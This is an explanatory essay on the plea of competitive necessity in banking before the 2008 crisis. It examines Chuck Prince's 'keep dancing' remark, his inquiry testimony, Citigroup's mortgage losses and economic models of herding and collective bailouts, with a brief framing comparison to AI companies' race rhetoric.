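# The "Keep Dancing" Defense: Banks' Pleas of Competitive Necessity Before 2008 and AI Race Rhetoric

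## What did Citigroup's chief executive mean by "still dancing"?

A firm pleads competitive necessity when it claims that its rivals' conduct left it no workable alternative to taking a risk. Bankers made this plea repeatedly around the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, when losses on American home loans spread through the world's largest banks and governments had to rescue several of them. In the best-known example, Charles "Chuck" Prince, then chairman and chief executive of the American bank Citigroup, told the *Financial Times* in July 2007 that while the music played "you've got to get up and dance". Some leaders of frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general AI models, now make a similar argument that they cannot slow down alone while competitors carry on. The bankers' plea is easier to judge because the losses have already happened and investigators have questioned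 the people who made it.

Prince was talking about loans for corporate takeovers. Many people have since quoted his sentence as though it explained the mortgage securities over which he resigned four months later.

### A bank, a lawyer and the buyout boom

The bank Citicorp merged with Travelers Group, an insurance and securities company, in 1998 to form Citigroup. By Prince's figures, Citigroup had about 350,000 employees and a balance sheet of about $2 trillion. It ran a consumer bank in the United States, a large international business, and a corporate and securities arm that lent to companies and traded bonds.

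Prince was a lawyer by training. According to a biography from New York University's business school, he started at US Steel in 1975 and moved four years later to Commercial Credit, a lender that grew by acquisition into Travelers. He became general counsel of the merged company, ran its corporate and investment bank from 2002, and took over as chief executive in October 2003. His background was not in bond trading, a point he raised when investigators later asked what he could have done differently.

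A leveraged loan is a loan to a company that already has a lot of debt, often to pay for the company's purchase by a private equity firm. Private equity firms raise money from investors to buy companies and resell them later. The firm pays part of the price and borrows the rest, and the company it buys carries the debt. A bank like Citigroup promises the loan before the deal closes, collects a fee for arranging it, and sells most of it to outside investors. The risk for the bank is that investors lose interest between the promise and the sale. It then has to keep debt it meant to sell, on terms it accepted when buyers were plentiful, and write down its value.

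Credit was cheap and willing investors were plentiful in the first half of 2007. Bankers called this "liquidity", and it let private equity firms demand ever easier terms. Defaults also seemed unlikely. That July, a writer for Time noted that the rating agency Moody's had just reported the lowest global default rate on risky corporate debt since 1995. Prince later said that Citigroup at the time had just had the best six months in its 200-year history.

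### The interview in Japan

Prince gave the interview in Japan, and the *Financial Times* published it on July 9, 2007. Popik's *We have to dance until the music stops* gives the headline as "Citigroup chief stays bullish on buy-outs". In the famous passage, Prince said that "when the music stops, in terms of liquidity, things will be complicated", but that "as long as the music is playing" you have "got to get up and dance". He then said of Citigroup, "We're still dancing."

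People who quote the remark tend to leave out the forecast in its first sentence, which bothered Prince. He thanked an investigator who read him the whole remark in 2010. The forecast shows that he expected the boom to end, so he was less naive than the short version suggests, but it also means he kept lending into a boom he expected to end badly.

The interview was about private equity deals. The passage that Time's writer quoted the same day introduces Citigroup as one of the biggest providers of finance for these deals, and Prince denied that the bank was pulling back from them. Subprime mortgages, which are home loans to borrowers with weak credit records, also came up. Prince told the newspaper that the party would end at some point, and that there was so much liquidity that the turmoil in the American subprime market would not disrupt it. He was treating the mortgage turmoil as an outside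 disturbance that the buyout business could withstand, and within weeks he was proved wrong.

Readers at the time took the remark as a comment on takeover lending, not home loans. Time's writer thought it "quite an elegant explanation of why financial bubbles persist", since a bank that pulls out early gives up its fees for the rest of the boom. The blogger Yves Smith, quoted in the same post, replied that even if Citigroup kept few buyout loans on its own books, enough deals would go bad to cause an outcry over who was responsible. She also thought Prince was far too confident that he would know when to get out, given that everyone else planned to stay in as long as possible.

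Investors stopped buying leveraged loans soon afterwards. On August 6, a Mail & Guardian columnist, judging Prince by the interview alone, doubted in *Bubble, bubble, toil and trouble* (2007) that he was a wise man. Prince still sounded cheerful in public. "We are not scared," he told the *New York Times* that month, in remarks relayed by International Business Times, though he conceded that investors who used to buy the loans eagerly on easy terms were now holding back. He was more pessimistic in an August 15 letter to Citigroup's directors about the credit markets. "Whatever you have read, the reality is probably worse," he wrote, describing a difficult and dangerous situation with few precedents.

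Prince's public confidence in August did not match what he was writing privately that month. His July remark too may have left out private doubts, since a chief executive speaking to a newspaper is also speaking to clients, shareholders and his own staff. The main evidence on whether it did is his later account.

### What Prince told the commission

Prince gave his fullest explanation of the remark to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC), which Congress created to investigate the causes of the crisis. Its investigators questioned him in New York on March 17, 2010, and *Interview of Charles O. Prince* (2010) is the transcript. The commission published its report in January 2011.

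He told the investigators that private equity firms had pushed the banks into loan terms that were very favorable to borrowers and very unfavorable to lenders. The loans were legal, but he doubted that they were "smart for the lender to do". Even so, he had believed in 2007, and still believed in 2010, that no major bank could stop making them on its own. Nor could the banks privately agree to stop together. He said that if he had called his counterparts to propose it, lawyers would have told him he was going to jail. In his view, a bank had to take part as long as that situation lasted. He conceded that he had put the point "either unartfully" or "too artfully", and insisted that it had "nothing to do with the mortgage business" or with what later went wrong.

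In the transcript, Prince says he thought the loans were a bad bargain and felt trapped, whereas in the *Financial Times* he had dismissed fears about the buyout boom. Some suspicion of the later account is fair, since he gave it nearly three years afterward, with his lawyers in the room, to an inquiry into a catastrophe at his own company. But his original remark already implied compulsion in the words "got to". He also says that at a dinner in the summer of 2007 he asked regulators to tighten such lending, and Henry Paulson, then Treasury secretary, recalled the request in his memoirs. Both versions can be true, since a bank can believe it has no way out of a business and still enjoy the record profits while they last.

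In the March interview, Prince referred to "a number of reasons" why Citigroup could not stop alone, but he did not give them and the investigators did not press him. He gave two in public on April 8, 2010, when he testified in Washington beside Robert Rubin, a former Treasury secretary who had chaired the executive committee of Citigroup's board. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the exchange, and the blog Naked Capitalism quoted its report the same day. Prince said Citigroup could have lost market share or key employees if it had turned away from the kinds of bets that so many other firms were making. He emphasized the employees most, saying it would have been impossible to tell the bankers that Citigroup would not participate and "expect to have any people left".

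Prince's argument was that a bank's buyout business consists mainly of people who have clients. If Citigroup alone declined the deals, those people would earn less, and a rival that was still lending would hire them along with their contacts. Citigroup would then have no business to return to when the market recovered, so it would lose much more than a few quarters of fees. Prince gave no figures for this loss and no example of a team that had left a more cautious bank.

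Bill Thomas, the commission's vice chairman and a former Republican congressman from California, told Prince, "You weren't going to be the lemming that stopped." Thomas did not dispute that stopping would have been costly or that banks were following one another. He refused to treat this as an excuse, since someone who sees the danger and follows the others anyway has still made a choice. Prince answered that he had asked regulators to curb risk-taking across the industry, in effect a common rule that would bind all competitors at once. The post's author doubted him and wrote that he would like to see the evidence.

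The same author also objected to the usual reading of the dancing remark as a teenager's excuse that everybody was doing it. He took Prince to mean that the authorities had created an environment that rewarded risk, and that Prince felt compelled to compete in it. This fairly paraphrases what Prince told the commission in both sessions. It also shifts much of the responsibility onto the people who set the rules, which was obviously in Prince's interest.

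### The losses that ended his tenure

Prince lost his job over a business in a different part of the bank. Wall Street firms bought subprime mortgages in bulk, pooled them, and sold investors securities that paid out from the homeowners' monthly payments. A collateralized debt obligation, or CDO, was a security that paid out from a pool of debts, in this case largely mortgage securities. Its layers absorbed losses in order, starting from the bottom. The super-senior layer at the top lost money only after losses had wiped out every layer beneath it, and before the crisis bankers and rating agencies thought it nearly free of risk. Prince described the process to investigators as a flood rising from one level to the next, which his traders had assured him would never reach the top.

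Citigroup sold the lower layers and kept many of the top ones. "Our guys didn't sell the super seniors," Prince said, and he thought this was the whole difference between Citigroup and a bank that came through better. Citigroup had also issued liquidity puts, promises to fund or buy back a security if investors would no longer fund it. The owner of a super-senior layer would fund it by selling commercial paper, a short-term IOU that has to be renewed repeatedly. If nobody wanted the paper, Citigroup had to provide the money. Prince pointed out that banks routinely sell similar backup lines to industrial companies and seldom have to pay out on them. The resemblance made the puts look routine, but they could bring back in full a risk that seemed to have left the bank, and would do so exactly when mortgage securities were in trouble.

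Some people inside Citigroup knew about these holdings well before Prince says he did. The bank's June 2007 presentation to the Securities and Exchange Commission included a super-senior position of $14.6 billion. Staff left such holdings out of their subprime total because the rating agencies put the chance of default below 0.01 percent. Prince testified that he did not recall seeing the document before he prepared for the interview, and that he did not know until September 2007 that Citigroup owned super-senior layers at all. On July 30 he had received by email a presentation that put the whole industry's likely CDO losses at $50 billion to $100 billion. His August letter to the board did not mention CDOs. It named two problems, leveraged lending and subprime, and described Citigroup's subprime exposure as the more limited. When the investigators asked about the omission, he doubted that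 he had been thinking of the bank as having any CDO exposure.

This is hard to believe at first, because a September 2007 presentation to Prince ranked Citigroup first or second in the CDO business. Prince replied that the business was "too small" for anyone to report on it at his level. He said that hearing that a bank with a $2 trillion balance sheet held $40 billion of top-rated, supposedly riskless paper would not have caught his attention. A warning about a one-in-a-billion chance of loss would have been useless to him, he said, since everything carries some such chance. The $40 billion was only 2 percent of the balance sheet, but that is a poor measure of what a bank can afford to lose. Losses come out of shareholders' capital, which is much smaller than total assets, so a holding that is small relative to assets can be very large relative to capital.

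In mid-September, Thomas Maheras, who ran Citigroup's trading businesses, mentioned the super-senior holdings at a meeting of senior managers, almost in passing as Prince remembered it. The liquidity puts came up about a week later. For the next month Prince held near-daily calls in which Maheras insisted that the bank was "never going to lose a penny" on the holdings, while Gary Crittenden, the chief financial officer, and David Bushnell, the chief risk officer, urged caution. Maheras left in the second week of October. At about the same time, the rating agencies cut thousands of mortgage securities from their highest grade to junk, within a day or two by Prince's account, and the reasoning for leaving the holdings out of the totals no longer held.

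On a recorded call dated October 1, Crittenden told investors that the subprime exposure of Citigroup's lending and structuring business had fallen from $24 billion at the start of the year to $13 billion at the end of June, and had declined slightly since. The $13 billion did not include the super-senior layers or the liquidity puts. On the last Saturday of October, Crittenden telephoned Prince and told him that the expected loss had risen from a couple of hundred million dollars to $8 billion. Prince says that when he got home he told his wife he would resign if the estimate proved right. He went through the analysis with Crittenden on the Monday, became convinced, and submitted his resignation.

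Several directors argued with Prince for some days before they accepted his resignation. On Sunday, November 4, 2007, Citigroup disclosed $55 billion of subprime exposure, about $42 billion more than its October figure. The increase nearly matches the $43 billion in high-risk securities that Prince and Rubin said they had learned about belatedly, according to Bruno (2010), in *Images of the day*. The same day, Citigroup announced write-downs of $8 billion to $11 billion, according to Mother Jones' *Citi’s Fallen Gurus Repent*, and Prince's resignation became public. The bank later needed $45 billion of taxpayer help, according to ABC News (2010).

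Citigroup also lost money on leveraged loans, the business in which Prince said he had to keep dancing. It wrote down about $1.4 billion on them for the third quarter of 2007. That would have been embarrassing in an ordinary year, but the first estimate of the mortgage losses was six to eight times as large.

Maheras (2010) cast some doubt on Prince's claim of ignorance, telling the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that he strongly believed the board and the most senior managers had received appropriate information about the investment bank's activities. But bank supervisors had written in the minutes of a 2007 meeting that the nature, origin and size of the CDO exposure were "surprising to many in senior management and the board", a passage the commission later published among the quotations its members used at the April hearings. The minutes support Prince's claim that he did not know,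 but not that his ignorance was excusable. The supervisors also wrote that management had not fully appreciated the market risk of the buyout loans it had yet to sell or of the super-senior holdings.

Outsiders also underrated the danger. Salmon (2007), in *Why Chuck Prince Should Embrace His Unexciting Side*, wrote in August 2007 that Citigroup's shares had fallen from $55 to $45 in two months. He found this puzzling because he thought a subprime meltdown would barely hurt such a large, international bank.

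### How the sentence came to stand for the mortgage losses

By 2010 writers were applying Prince's remark about buyouts to the wider financial crisis. Shortly before the April hearing, a columnist for The Independent wrote that if one quotation distilled the essence of the credit crisis it was Prince's, and placed it "just weeks before the mortgage market began hurtling toward the basement". The Mother Jones writer had him comparing the global financial markets to musical chairs. His public defense of the remark added to the confusion, because he gave it to a panel that had met to discuss home loans, on the second day of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's three-day hearing, *Subprime Lending and Securitization and Government-Sponsored Enterprises (GSEs)* (2010).

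The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission used the quote more carefully in its final report. *All In*, the chapter on the height of the boom, covers leveraged loans and commercial real estate under the heading "You've got to get up and dance," and mortgage fraud and weak checks on home loans under other headings.

This distinction matters because people can say that competition forced a decision only if they made it, saw its risk and judged that refusing would be worse. Prince claims all of this for leveraged loans. But he says he did not know the bank had the super-senior holdings and would have seen no danger in them if he had, so rivals cannot have pressed him into keeping them. The people below him who chose to keep them may have felt such pressure, but Prince described them as acting in good faith on a mistaken belief that the holdings were safe. His defense on mortgages was that practically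 everyone had missed the danger. He named Merrill Lynch, Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, smaller and more specialized firms run by people who had traded for a living, and said that if he had ordered his traders to sell in the spring of 2007 he would have "sounded like a lunatic".

His account of the subprime business makes it hard to apply the dancing remark there. He testified that he had turned down a deal with Ameriquest, a large subprime lender, along with several other chances to buy lower-quality loans, and that he had told the consumer finance staff not to make such loans. He acknowledged in his August letter to the board that Citigroup still bought some in larger portfolios and underwrote securities that drew on other lenders' subprime loans. But by his own account, he was able to turn down part of the mortgage business while rivals accepted it, and the bank did not collapse as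 a result.

The commissioners gave Prince little credit for that restraint. At the hearing, Thomas and the commission's chairman, Phil Angelides, challenged Prince and Rubin over the mortgage losses. "You either were pulling the levers or asleep at the switch," Angelides said, according to the PBS NewsHour transcript *Citygroup Finger-Pointing* (2010). Prince and Rubin had pointed to lax regulation of the firms that made the original loans. Thomas, as HousingWire reported, compared this to a shoe manufacturer blaming the leather supplier for bad shoes. "You didn't have to do it," he told them, referring to packaging subprime mortgages into securities. Prince had never claimed that he had to do that.

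## Can competition force a lender to take risks it thinks unwise?

Prince claimed that he had to make buyout loans even though he thought they were a bad deal for the lender. Competition can trap lenders in this way, as economists had described long before 2007, but only under particular conditions. The plea of competitive necessity ("the plea") tends to hide those conditions because it combines several claims without separating them.

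### What a banker has to show

People usually take the defense to mean that holding back alone is ruinous. That is true only if a bank that stops while its rivals carry on loses more than it would by joining them. A bank that gives up two years of fees, keeps its main clients and returns after the crash has lost income by being cautious, but caution was still a workable choice. Prince described the market share and key staff Citigroup would have lost by staying out, but did not compare those losses with what the bank stood to lose by taking part.

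Bankers also say that holding back would change nothing, because somebody else would make the loans. That is true if rivals have enough money and are willing to lend to every borrower the cautious bank turns away. The argument is about harm to others, so it could be true even of a bank that could easily afford to stop. It is more believable from a small lender than from one as large as Citigroup.

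Another claim is that any competent manager would have done the same. If so, able managers at different banks in the same market should have made similar choices. *Problem Loans at New England Banks, 1989 to 1992*, a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, examined whether the banks with the worst loans had less skilled managers or had chosen riskier policies, such as lending out more of their assets or accepting riskier customers. Evidence from the banks' profit and cost efficiency pointed to riskier policies. Managers' conscious decisions about loan risk and capital helped explain why some banks survived the region's real estate crisis. The comparison is imperfect because the banks did not all face identical borrowers, but it suggests that managers had room to choose.

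The last claim is that only a common rule could have stopped the lending. This is true only if no bank would have stopped on its own and the banks could not have made and kept a private agreement to stop. Prince asserted both. The claim also requires that every bank would have been better off if all of them had stopped, which bankers rarely state.

### Two banks in a boom

Whether competition can force a bank to lend against its judgment depends heavily on the size of the costs, as a small example shows. Two similar banks must decide whether to lend into a boom that both expect to end. If both hold back, each gets 0. If both lend, each earns 10 in fees and later loses 14 on the loans, for a net of -4. If only one lends, it earns the same 10 but loses only 8, because it can pick its borrowers and doesn't have to match a rival's loose terms, so it nets +2. The bank that held back gets -6, because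 clients and staff move to the lender.

If its rival holds back, a bank gains 2 by lending and nothing by holding back. If its rival lends, it loses 4 by lending and 6 by holding back. Lending is better either way, so both banks lend, and each ends up 4 worse off than if neither had. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promising each other to hold back would not solve the problem, because either bank could gain 2 by breaking its promise while the other kept its own. Both would therefore welcome a regulator who stopped them both from lending.

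With these numbers, a bank that holds back alone does worse than one that joins in, and a common rule would help. But loan losses come to 28 when both banks lend and 8 when only one does, so a bank that stayed out would prevent losses of 20. Its chief executive could therefore honestly say that the bank could not afford to stop, but not that stopping would have done no good.

Now suppose that holding back alone costs a bank 3 instead of 6, while the boom, the fees and the loan losses stay the same. A bank whose rival is lending loses 4 if it joins and 3 if it stays out, so it should stay out, and the plea of necessity fails. Each bank would still like to be the only lender, so probably one will lend and the other will not. A rival's lending compels a bank to lend only if staying out costs more than lending together, which here means more than 4.

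In the final case, the cost is 6 again, but the government absorbs 5 of each bank's loss when both lend. It does so only when both are in trouble, because it can leave a single failing bank to its creditors. Each bank now gets +1 when both lend and 0 when neither does, so neither wants a common rule. The lending loses 8 in total, but taxpayers pay 10, so the banks gain 2 between them.

| One bank's result | Starting numbers | Holding back alone costs 3 | Rescue absorbs 5 for each bank if both lend |
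|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It lends alone | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| It holds back while its rival lends | -6 | -3 | -6 |
| Both lend | -4 | -4 | +1 |

Even if a bank lost nothing by holding back alone, the rescue would still make it more profitable to join a rival that was lending, with a payoff of +1 instead of 0. A banker in that position could truthfully say that he would fall behind by stopping, but all his bank would give up is its share of a public subsidy.

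These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for 2007, but economists have worked out where each might come from.

### Being wrong in company

The oldest explanation concerns the banker's reputation. During a banking crisis in Germany, the British economist John Maynard Keynes wrote in *The Consequences to the Banks of the Collapse of Money Values* (1931) that a "sound" banker does not foresee danger and avoid it. When he is ruined, it is "in a conventional and orthodox way with his fellows", which protects him from blame. This sounds like an early version of the dancing remark, but Keynes thought most bankers did not see the danger. The same essay, as it appears in *Essays in Persuasion*, calls them "by nature blind", so they could not say that competition made them take a risk they had recognized.

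Scharfstein and Stein's *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990) models herding, in which managers copy other firms because being wrong alone hurts their reputations more than being wrong together. Managers decide in turn whether to invest, and each wants the job market to think well of his judgment. Able managers tend to receive similar information because it reflects something real about the market, while the information of less able managers is noise. Observers therefore treat agreement as a sign of ability, so the second manager may copy the first even when he has good private reasons to doubt the investment.

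A made-up example shows how copying can protect a manager's reputation. Suppose half of all managers are able, and that able managers all read the market the same way, rightly or wrongly, while the rest in effect toss coins. An observer sees two managers' choices and takes them as honest opinions. Before anyone knows who was right, the observer's estimate of the chance that the second manager is able rises from 50 to 60 percent if the choices match and falls to 33 percent if they differ. If the investment then fails, a manager who copied shares the blame.

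Ottaviani and Sørensen, in a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that, except in special cases, managers in the paper's model herd even if able managers do not have similar information. The theory therefore applies more widely.

Rajan (1994), in *Why Bank Credit Policies Fluctuate*, applied the concern for reputation to bank lending. He asked why banks loosen and tighten credit together when, in principle, each should lend to any borrower whose project is worth funding. He argued that managers have short horizons and that each manager's credit policy influences and responds to the policies of other banks. His evidence came from the New England banking crisis of the early 1990s.

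Three economists at the Bank of England turned this idea into a model with Prince's name in it. Aikman, Haldane and Nelson (2010), in *Curbing the Credit Cycle*, imagine a banker who discovers that an asset has gone bad. He can admit a loss of 1 immediately, or he can adopt a risky policy that hides the loss for now with some probability, q, but always adds a long-run cost, c. Investors cannot see his policy. They see only his earnings, and from these they guess whether he is able. If the banker puts a weight w on his reputation and 1 - w on the bank's long-run value, he chooses the risky policy when

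w × (gain in reputation) > (1 - w) × (c - q).

The gain in reputation is the increase in the probability, in investors' eyes, that the banker is able. If c is 0.8 and q is 0.5, the risky policy is a bad deal for the bank. A banker who gives equal weight to his reputation and the bank's value will choose it only if it improves his reputation by more than 30 percentage points. If he gives reputation a weight of 0.8, an improvement of 7.5 points is enough.

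Risky lending does more for a banker's reputation when the economy is doing well and when many other banks are already taking the risk. In good times investors blame poor earnings on the banker, whereas in a slump everybody's assets are bad and losses carry little stigma. A banker who reports a loss also stands out more when his rivals are all reporting profits. Aikman and colleagues call the first effect the "Prince constraint" and the second the "Keynes constraint". Together they can push a whole industry into risky lending once the economy is strong enough.

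The model also gives the best argument for a common rule. When a regulator makes risky policies less attractive at every bank, each banker has a direct reason to avoid them and also expects fewer rivals to take the risk, which makes caution less embarrassing. A bank that imposes the same limit on itself gets only the direct effect.

But these theories of reputation are an awkward defense for a bank. In the Bank of England model, a banker who doesn't care about his reputation always takes the loss at once, no matter how strong the economy is or how many rivals are gambling. His rivals' gambling threatens his standing with investors but doesn't change the bank's best policy. So he has a workable alternative to gambling, which is better for the bank but worse for him. The pressure in the model also differs from the one Prince testified about, since losing bankers and market share would hurt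 Citigroup itself.

### Competition and lending standards

Competition can also change how much a bank gains from screening borrowers. *Lending Booms and Lending Standards* (Dell'Ariccia and Marquez, 2006) starts from the fact that a bank knows its own customers better than its competitors do. A new applicant may be a good risk looking for a lower rate, or another bank may have turned him down. The risk of lending to people other banks have rejected gives each bank a reason to screen applicants.

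In a boom, many loan applicants are new to every bank, so fewer of the applicants a bank doesn't know have been rejected by another bank. These applicants are safer on average, and screening catches too few bad borrowers to be worthwhile. Banks stop screening and compete for all applicants. Total lending grows, but loan quality and bank profits fall. Borrowers gain more than banks lose, although the risk of a financial crisis rises.

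The model partly supports the plea. Competition leaves banks with worse loans and less profit, and a single bank that kept screening applicants would only make its own position worse. But no lender in the model makes a loan it thinks unwise, because each has correctly judged that screening is no longer profitable. The model does not clearly support a common rule either. A rule that restored screening would raise the banks' profits at the borrowers' expense, and the public would gain only if the crises it prevented were costly enough.

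A blogger sided with Prince in a 2010 Credit Writedowns post, *Citigroup's Chuck Prince confirms that risky behaviour drives out prudent*. He wrote that the British mortgage bank Bradford & Bingley and similar lenders raised the most they would lend to 3.5 or four times a borrower's income, and that the limit eventually reached six times. In his account, a bank that kept the old limit lost business, and its shareholders would not tolerate that for long. He offered this as a description of how executives think and gave no figures on what cautious banks lost.

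Theory does not settle whether competition loosens or tightens lending standards. Other economists have argued that more lenders should mean tighter standards, because an applicant who has more banks to try has had more chances to be rejected. The question therefore needs data, and the closest study is *Credit Booms and Lending Standards* (Dell'Ariccia, Igan and Laeven, 2009), a working paper by economists at the International Monetary Fund.

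They used the records that American mortgage lenders must file on their applications, more than 50 million of them from 2000 to 2006, covering 387 metropolitan areas. They identified subprime lenders from a government list of subprime specialists. Their main measure of lending standards was the denial rate, the share of applications that lenders turned down, which averaged 50 percent at subprime lenders and 18 percent at prime lenders. They compared changes within each area over time, allowing for nationwide changes from year to year and for local incomes, unemployment, population and house prices.

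Subprime lenders denied a smaller share of applications where the number of applications grew faster. Their denial rates were about 4 percentage points lower where applications were one standard deviation higher, and about 3 points lower where the number of competing lenders was one standard deviation higher. Among prime lenders, the number of competitors made no detectable difference.

The most direct evidence on the plea concerns lenders that were already in a market when new ones arrived. Newcomers received about 8 percent of subprime applications in an average area and year. Where their share was 10 percentage points higher, established subprime lenders' denial rate, which averaged 51 percent, was about 1.5 points lower. The effect was much weaker among prime lenders. Dell'Ariccia and colleagues concluded that newcomers had "forced" local lenders to cut their standards (the quotation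 marks are theirs). The newcomers could borrow slightly more cheaply, paying interest of 2.7 percent of their liabilities, compared with 2.9 percent for established lenders.

Dell'Ariccia and colleagues checked whether newcomers had chosen areas because of the established lenders' denial rates, and found a correlation close to zero between past denial rates and later entry. It is harder to rule out that newcomers drew off some of the weakest applicants, which would lower the established lenders' denial rate even if those lenders had not changed their standards. The researchers also had no credit scores, so they could adjust only partly for the quality of applicants.

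Even at face value, the study shows only that lenders responded to rivals, not that they thought the new loans unwise. Many may have expected rising house prices to protect them. Others did not intend to keep the loans. Where the share of loans sold within a year was 10 percentage points higher, subprime denial rates were about 1.2 points lower up to 2003 and about 2.3 points lower from 2004. A lender that sells its loans passes on much of the 14 in the example above, so it can willingly lend alongside its rivals while someone else takes the loss.

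The finding about newcomers also comes from the 2009 version of the work. *Credit booms and lending standards*, the journal version (Dell'Ariccia, Igan and Laeven 2012), stresses growth in the demand for loans. Its summary reports that denial rates were lower where demand grew faster, and that lenders in those areas paid less attention to the size of a loan relative to the borrower's income. The summary does not mention new lenders, so people who cite the article as proof that competitors forced standards down are relying on the weaker part of its evidence.

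*Bank Risk Taking and the Real Economy*, a later paper by Favara and his co-authors, uses records of individual lending decisions from the mortgage boom to explore whether pressure on managers to focus on the short term could amplify a credit boom. One mechanism it discusses is that stock analysts tend to project recent earnings growth into the future, so a bank can temporarily lift its share price by taking more risk. The paper does not present this as the sole cause of the boom.

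*Foreseen Risks*, by Wachter and her co-authors, disputes the whole approach. It attributes riskier lending in good times to changes in the economy and in the value of a bank's future business, without relying on competitive pressure or bad incentives. If this is right, banks all lent more because they faced the same conditions, and a banker who felt pushed by his rivals was mostly watching them respond to those conditions too. The comparison of metropolitan areas is some evidence against this, since it removes the effect of nationwide changes, but local conditions could still account for part of the pattern.

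### Gambling on a shared rescue

The rescue in the example comes from *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts* (Farhi and Tirole, 2012). Moral hazard is the temptation to take more risk when somebody else will bear part of the loss. It is collective here because the rescue happens only if enough banks are in trouble.

In Farhi and Tirole's model, banks fund long-term investments with short-term debt that they must keep renewing. If a shock hits and lenders refuse to renew, the central bank can help by cutting interest rates. But a rate cut affects the whole economy, damages the central bank's credibility and encourages the next round of risk-taking. This harm is much the same whether the central bank is saving two banks or twenty, so it cuts rates only when many banks need help. A bank can therefore expect a rescue only if many others gamble too, and if they do,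 a bank that stays careful earns less and gets nothing from the rescue. Farhi and Tirole write that it is "unwise to play safely while everyone else gambles", and they attach a footnote quoting Prince.

Bankers in this model even want their risks to go wrong at the same time as other banks' risks, because a bank that fails alone gets no help. In standard finance theory, by contrast, a firm likes to have money when others are short of it. Some banks may also be in danger by mistake, having misjudged how easily they could renew their debts. Their mistake makes a rescue more likely, which raises the reward for others who take the same risk deliberately.

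Citigroup was heavily exposed through off-balance-sheet vehicles that Citibank ran and had promised to support. Farhi and Tirole report that in January 2007 these vehicles' short-term debt equaled 77.4 percent of Citibank's equity. For the Dutch bank ABN Amro, the figure was 201.1 percent.

They recommend limiting short-term debt or requiring holdings of assets that can be sold quickly, at least for the institutions that governments are most tempted to save. Breaking up large banks would not help in their model, because the trouble comes from the number of banks exposed together, not the size of any one. Such a limit is a common rule, but the bankers in the example would lobby against it because it would take away their +1.

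The theory does not show that Prince or anyone else was counting on a rescue. If he sincerely asked regulators to restrain buyout lending for everyone, he acted like a banker who expected to lose by lending alongside his rivals. Whether banks wanted common rules is therefore useful evidence about which version of the example applied to them.

### Rivals, or the bank's own staff?

The British economist John Kay, in his *Financial Times* column *Bankers, like gangs, just get carried away*, called Prince's metaphor "sociological and anthropological not economic". He argued that bonuses and limited liability could not fully explain bankers' behavior, because financial panics are older than either. He compared trading floors to teenage gangs and football crowds, where people do things together that few of them would do alone, and where questioning the shared beliefs means leaving the group.

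On this view, a chief executive often has to do what his subordinates want. Kay wrote that if Prince had pulled Citigroup back, he would have been deposed with the help of shareholders desperate for profit, conventionally minded directors and, "above all", his own subordinates, who were hungry for bonuses. Kay sympathized with Prince only briefly, given the size of his payoff.

Part of the pressure on Citigroup would have gone away if its rivals had stopped lending. Bankers who threaten to leave need somewhere to go, so the departures Prince feared were a form of competition between banks for staff. Shareholders also compare banks with one another. In *The bankers who couldn't stop dancing*, Foley (2010) pointed out that investment banks face that comparison every quarter, and that executives at Citigroup, UBS and Merrill Lynch feared angry investors would oust them if they fell behind. He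 thought reformers should try to lengthen shareholders' horizons as well as change bankers' pay.

Another part of the pressure would have stayed. A banker whose bonus depends on this year's fees, and who pays nothing back when the loans go bad, wants to lend whatever rival banks do. He collects his share of the 10 and leaves the 8 or the 14 to the shareholders. That pressure comes from the bank's own pay policy, which its directors and chief executive can change. They may answer that if they cut bonuses and other banks don't, their best people will leave for those banks, so competition is still a source of pressure. But a bank can keep people through a lean period with, for example, guaranteed pay or awards that they forfeit by leaving. If half of the 6 in the example comes from staff leaving, and such contracts would keep them at little cost, then holding back costs 3 and is the better choice.

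Kay's argument is stronger as an explanation of why a refusal by Prince might not have mattered. If Citigroup's board had replaced him with somebody willing to lend, the loans would have gone ahead and Prince would have lost his job for nothing. But Kay gives no example of a bank that removed its chief executive for being too careful. Prince said he had refused some subprime business, and he kept his job until the losses arrived.

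Kay also doubted that the executives had faced the question. He thought they were neither liars nor fools, but avoided asking questions whose answers they did not want to know. This explanation fits Citigroup's mortgage holdings better than it fits the buyout boom, whose end Prince had predicted.

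## Which other firms said their rivals left them no choice?

Prince explained himself in public, mostly after the losses. Executives at several other firms had set out similar reasoning earlier, in strategy papers and emails that investigators later obtained. These documents are better evidence of what executives believed, because people writing to colleagues in 2005 were not preparing to defend themselves in 2010. They also show that firms feared very different consequences of holding back.

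### Lenders that matched their rivals

Angelo Mozilo co-founded Countrywide in 1969 and built it into the largest mortgage lender in the United States. According to The New Yorker (2009), he used to say, "You need to make dust or eat dust, and I don't like eating dust." The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued him and two other executives in June 2009. The SEC's announcement, *Angelo Mozilo, David Sambol, and Eric Sieracki*, describes what Countrywide staff called a "supermarket" strategy, in which the company widened its lending rules to match any product a competitor offered.

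A rule like this can leave a lender with looser standards than any of the rivals it copies. Suppose one competitor accepts tiny down payments but checks incomes, and another skips the income check but requires a large down payment. A lender that matches both may end up accepting a tiny down payment from a borrower whose income it hasn't checked.

The SEC alleged that the three executives knew the loans were getting riskier and acknowledged internally that defaults would rise. In an April 2006 email, Mozilo described a subprime loan that covered the full price of a home as the most "toxic" product he had seen in his career. Countrywide lost $1.6 billion in the second half of 2007, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC seeks to introduce new evidence in upcoming trial of ex-Countrywide execs* (2010). In January 2008 Bank of America agreed to buy it for $4 billion, a fraction of its peak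 value. Mozilo later agreed to pay $67.5 million to settle the SEC's charges, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Mozilo Agrees to Pay $67.5 Million to Settle SEC Charges*. Because Countrywide was the country's largest lender, its matching of competitors looks more like an effort to stay first than to survive.

Washington Mutual, a savings bank, worried about Countrywide. James Vanasek, its chief credit officer and later chief risk officer from 1999 to 2005, told a Senate subcommittee in April 2010 that each loosening of standards was "incremental and defended as necessary to meet competition" (*Statement of James G. Vanasek*, 2010). Mortgage losses had run at less than a tenth of 1 percent from 1999 to 2003. Rising house prices hid the effect of each change, because borrowers in trouble could usually sell, but the changes were dangerous in combination.

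He also testified that loan officers "constantly threatened to quit and go to Countrywide or elsewhere" if the bank turned down their applications. Prince described the same threat, but Vanasek named a rival. Vanasek did not count how many officers left, and he blamed his own bank's pay system, which rewarded them for volume instead of quality.

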